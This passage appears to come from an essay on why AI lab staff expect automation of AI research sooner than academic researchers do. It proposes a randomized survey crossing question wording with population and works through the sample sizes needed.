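Lab staff sometimes know things that outsiders don't. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other preparation before releasing GPT-4, so its employees could see what the model did long before most researchers. If labs keep models capable of AI research internal, as many interviewees expected, this advantage will last longer. If inside knowledge explains the gap, outsiders' forecasts should move toward insiders' after each release. The drop between 2022 and 2023 fits that pattern, but a proper test would require insiders' forecasts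 from before the releases.

Company leaders also have reasons to sound optimistic in public. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, a startup founder, said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon may help with that. Employees who own shares have the same incentive, but weaker. Academics have incentives too, since a professor whose students will need research jobs may not want to believe that those jobs are about to disappear. An anonymous survey would reduce the pressure on both groups to give the answer expected of them, but it wouldn't stop their interests from influencing what they believe.

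Targets can make insiders' expectations look earlier than they are. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is more than 20 years earlier than the survey's date for that occupation. Suppose, though, that OpenAI privately thought it had a 20% chance of meeting the target, and that its yearly chance of success, if it hadn't yet succeeded, stayed constant. Its 50% date would then be in 2033, so a journalist who reported the target as a forecast would overstate the gap by five years.

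### A survey that could separate wording from population

To separate these causes, a survey would have to test both wordings on both groups at the same time. The organizers could invite authors from ESPAI's venues and research staff from several frontier labs, with the same invitation, payment and promise of anonymity. A random half of each group would get ESPAI's definition of automating the occupation of AI researcher, and the other half would get a milestone that people close to the labs use, such as Superhuman AI Researcher. Within each wording, half of the people would give probabilities for fixed years and half would give years for fixed probabilities.

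Each person should see only one milestone, straight after the welcome page. Everyone should also read the same instruction about whether to allow for wars, regulation or a deliberate slowdown. Otherwise the survey would repeat the mismatch between the instructions for HLMI and FAOL.

The most useful result would be the interaction, which measures whether wording affects the two groups differently:

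Interaction = (R₁ − R₂) − (L₁ − L₂)

R stands for researchers and L for lab staff, while 1 stands for the survey's wording and 2 for the labs' wording. Each term is the average natural logarithm of the stated wait until a 50% chance of automation. With logarithms, a wording that doubles everyone's stated wait adds the same amount for someone who expects five years as for someone who expects 50. The interaction is zero in the first three rows of the table of four explanations. In the fourth it is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the survey's wording doubles the researchers' stated wait and leaves the lab staff's unchanged.

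If the interaction were close to zero, the organizers could describe the disagreement with a single ratio for both wordings. If it were large, anyone stating how much sooner insiders expect automation would have to specify which question they meant.

The number of people needed in each combination of group and wording is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest interaction the survey should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms within each combination. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size δ. A reasonable choice for δ is 0.69, which means wording changes the wait by twice as large a factor in one group as in the other.

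In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of waits run from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. If the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve, their standard deviation, σ, is about 0.95 for HLMI and 1.1 for FAOL. The larger value gives 79 people per combination. Rounding up to 80 means surveying 160 researchers and 160 lab staff, or 40 people for each combination of group, wording and format.

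The result is sensitive to these assumptions:

| Assumptions | People per group and wording | Lab staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.1, wording effect differs by a factor of 2 | 80 | 160 |
| σ = 1.1, wording effect differs by a factor of 1.5 | 231 | 462 |
| σ = 1.7, wording effect differs by a factor of 2 | 189 | 378 |

The standard errors in the 2019 regression imply the larger σ of 1.7. That survey included the fixed-years format, which spreads the dates out because analysts often have to extend a curve far beyond a person's answers to find a 50% date. Answers of "never" would need special treatment, since even on a logarithmic scale a few waits of 100 million years could distort an average. The organizers could set an upper limit in advance or compare medians, though using medians would require a somewhat larger sample.

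A survey that compared the two groups under one wording would need 40 people in each group to detect a twofold difference. Detecting an interaction between group and wording takes four times as many people because the interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error. Testing whether that interaction depends on the answer format would require another fourfold increase.

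Recruiting lab staff would be the hardest part. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 survey, 160 answers would require about 1,070 invitations, and companies might discourage their employees from taking part. Colleagues also influence each other's views, so 160 people from five companies would represent lab staff less well than 160 unconnected people. This matters less for the interaction than for the difference between the groups. If the organizers randomize the wording within each company, an opinion shared across a company affects answers to both wordings equally and cancels out.

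Some existing projects already have part of what the experiment needs. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same LEAP questions to AI scientists and people in industry. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with four other groups, including academic economists and highly accurate forecasters. The study was about the American economy and didn't include academic AI researchers as a group, but it shows that company employees will take part in such comparisons.

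Randomizing the wording would still not explain why the groups disagree, because nobody can randomly assign people to work at a lab. To find out why, the survey organizers would have to question the same people repeatedly, including some who move between universities and labs. If their forecasts changed only after the move, something about working at a lab would be the likely cause. If those who joined labs had expected early automation before they moved, the labs would be hiring people who already held that view.
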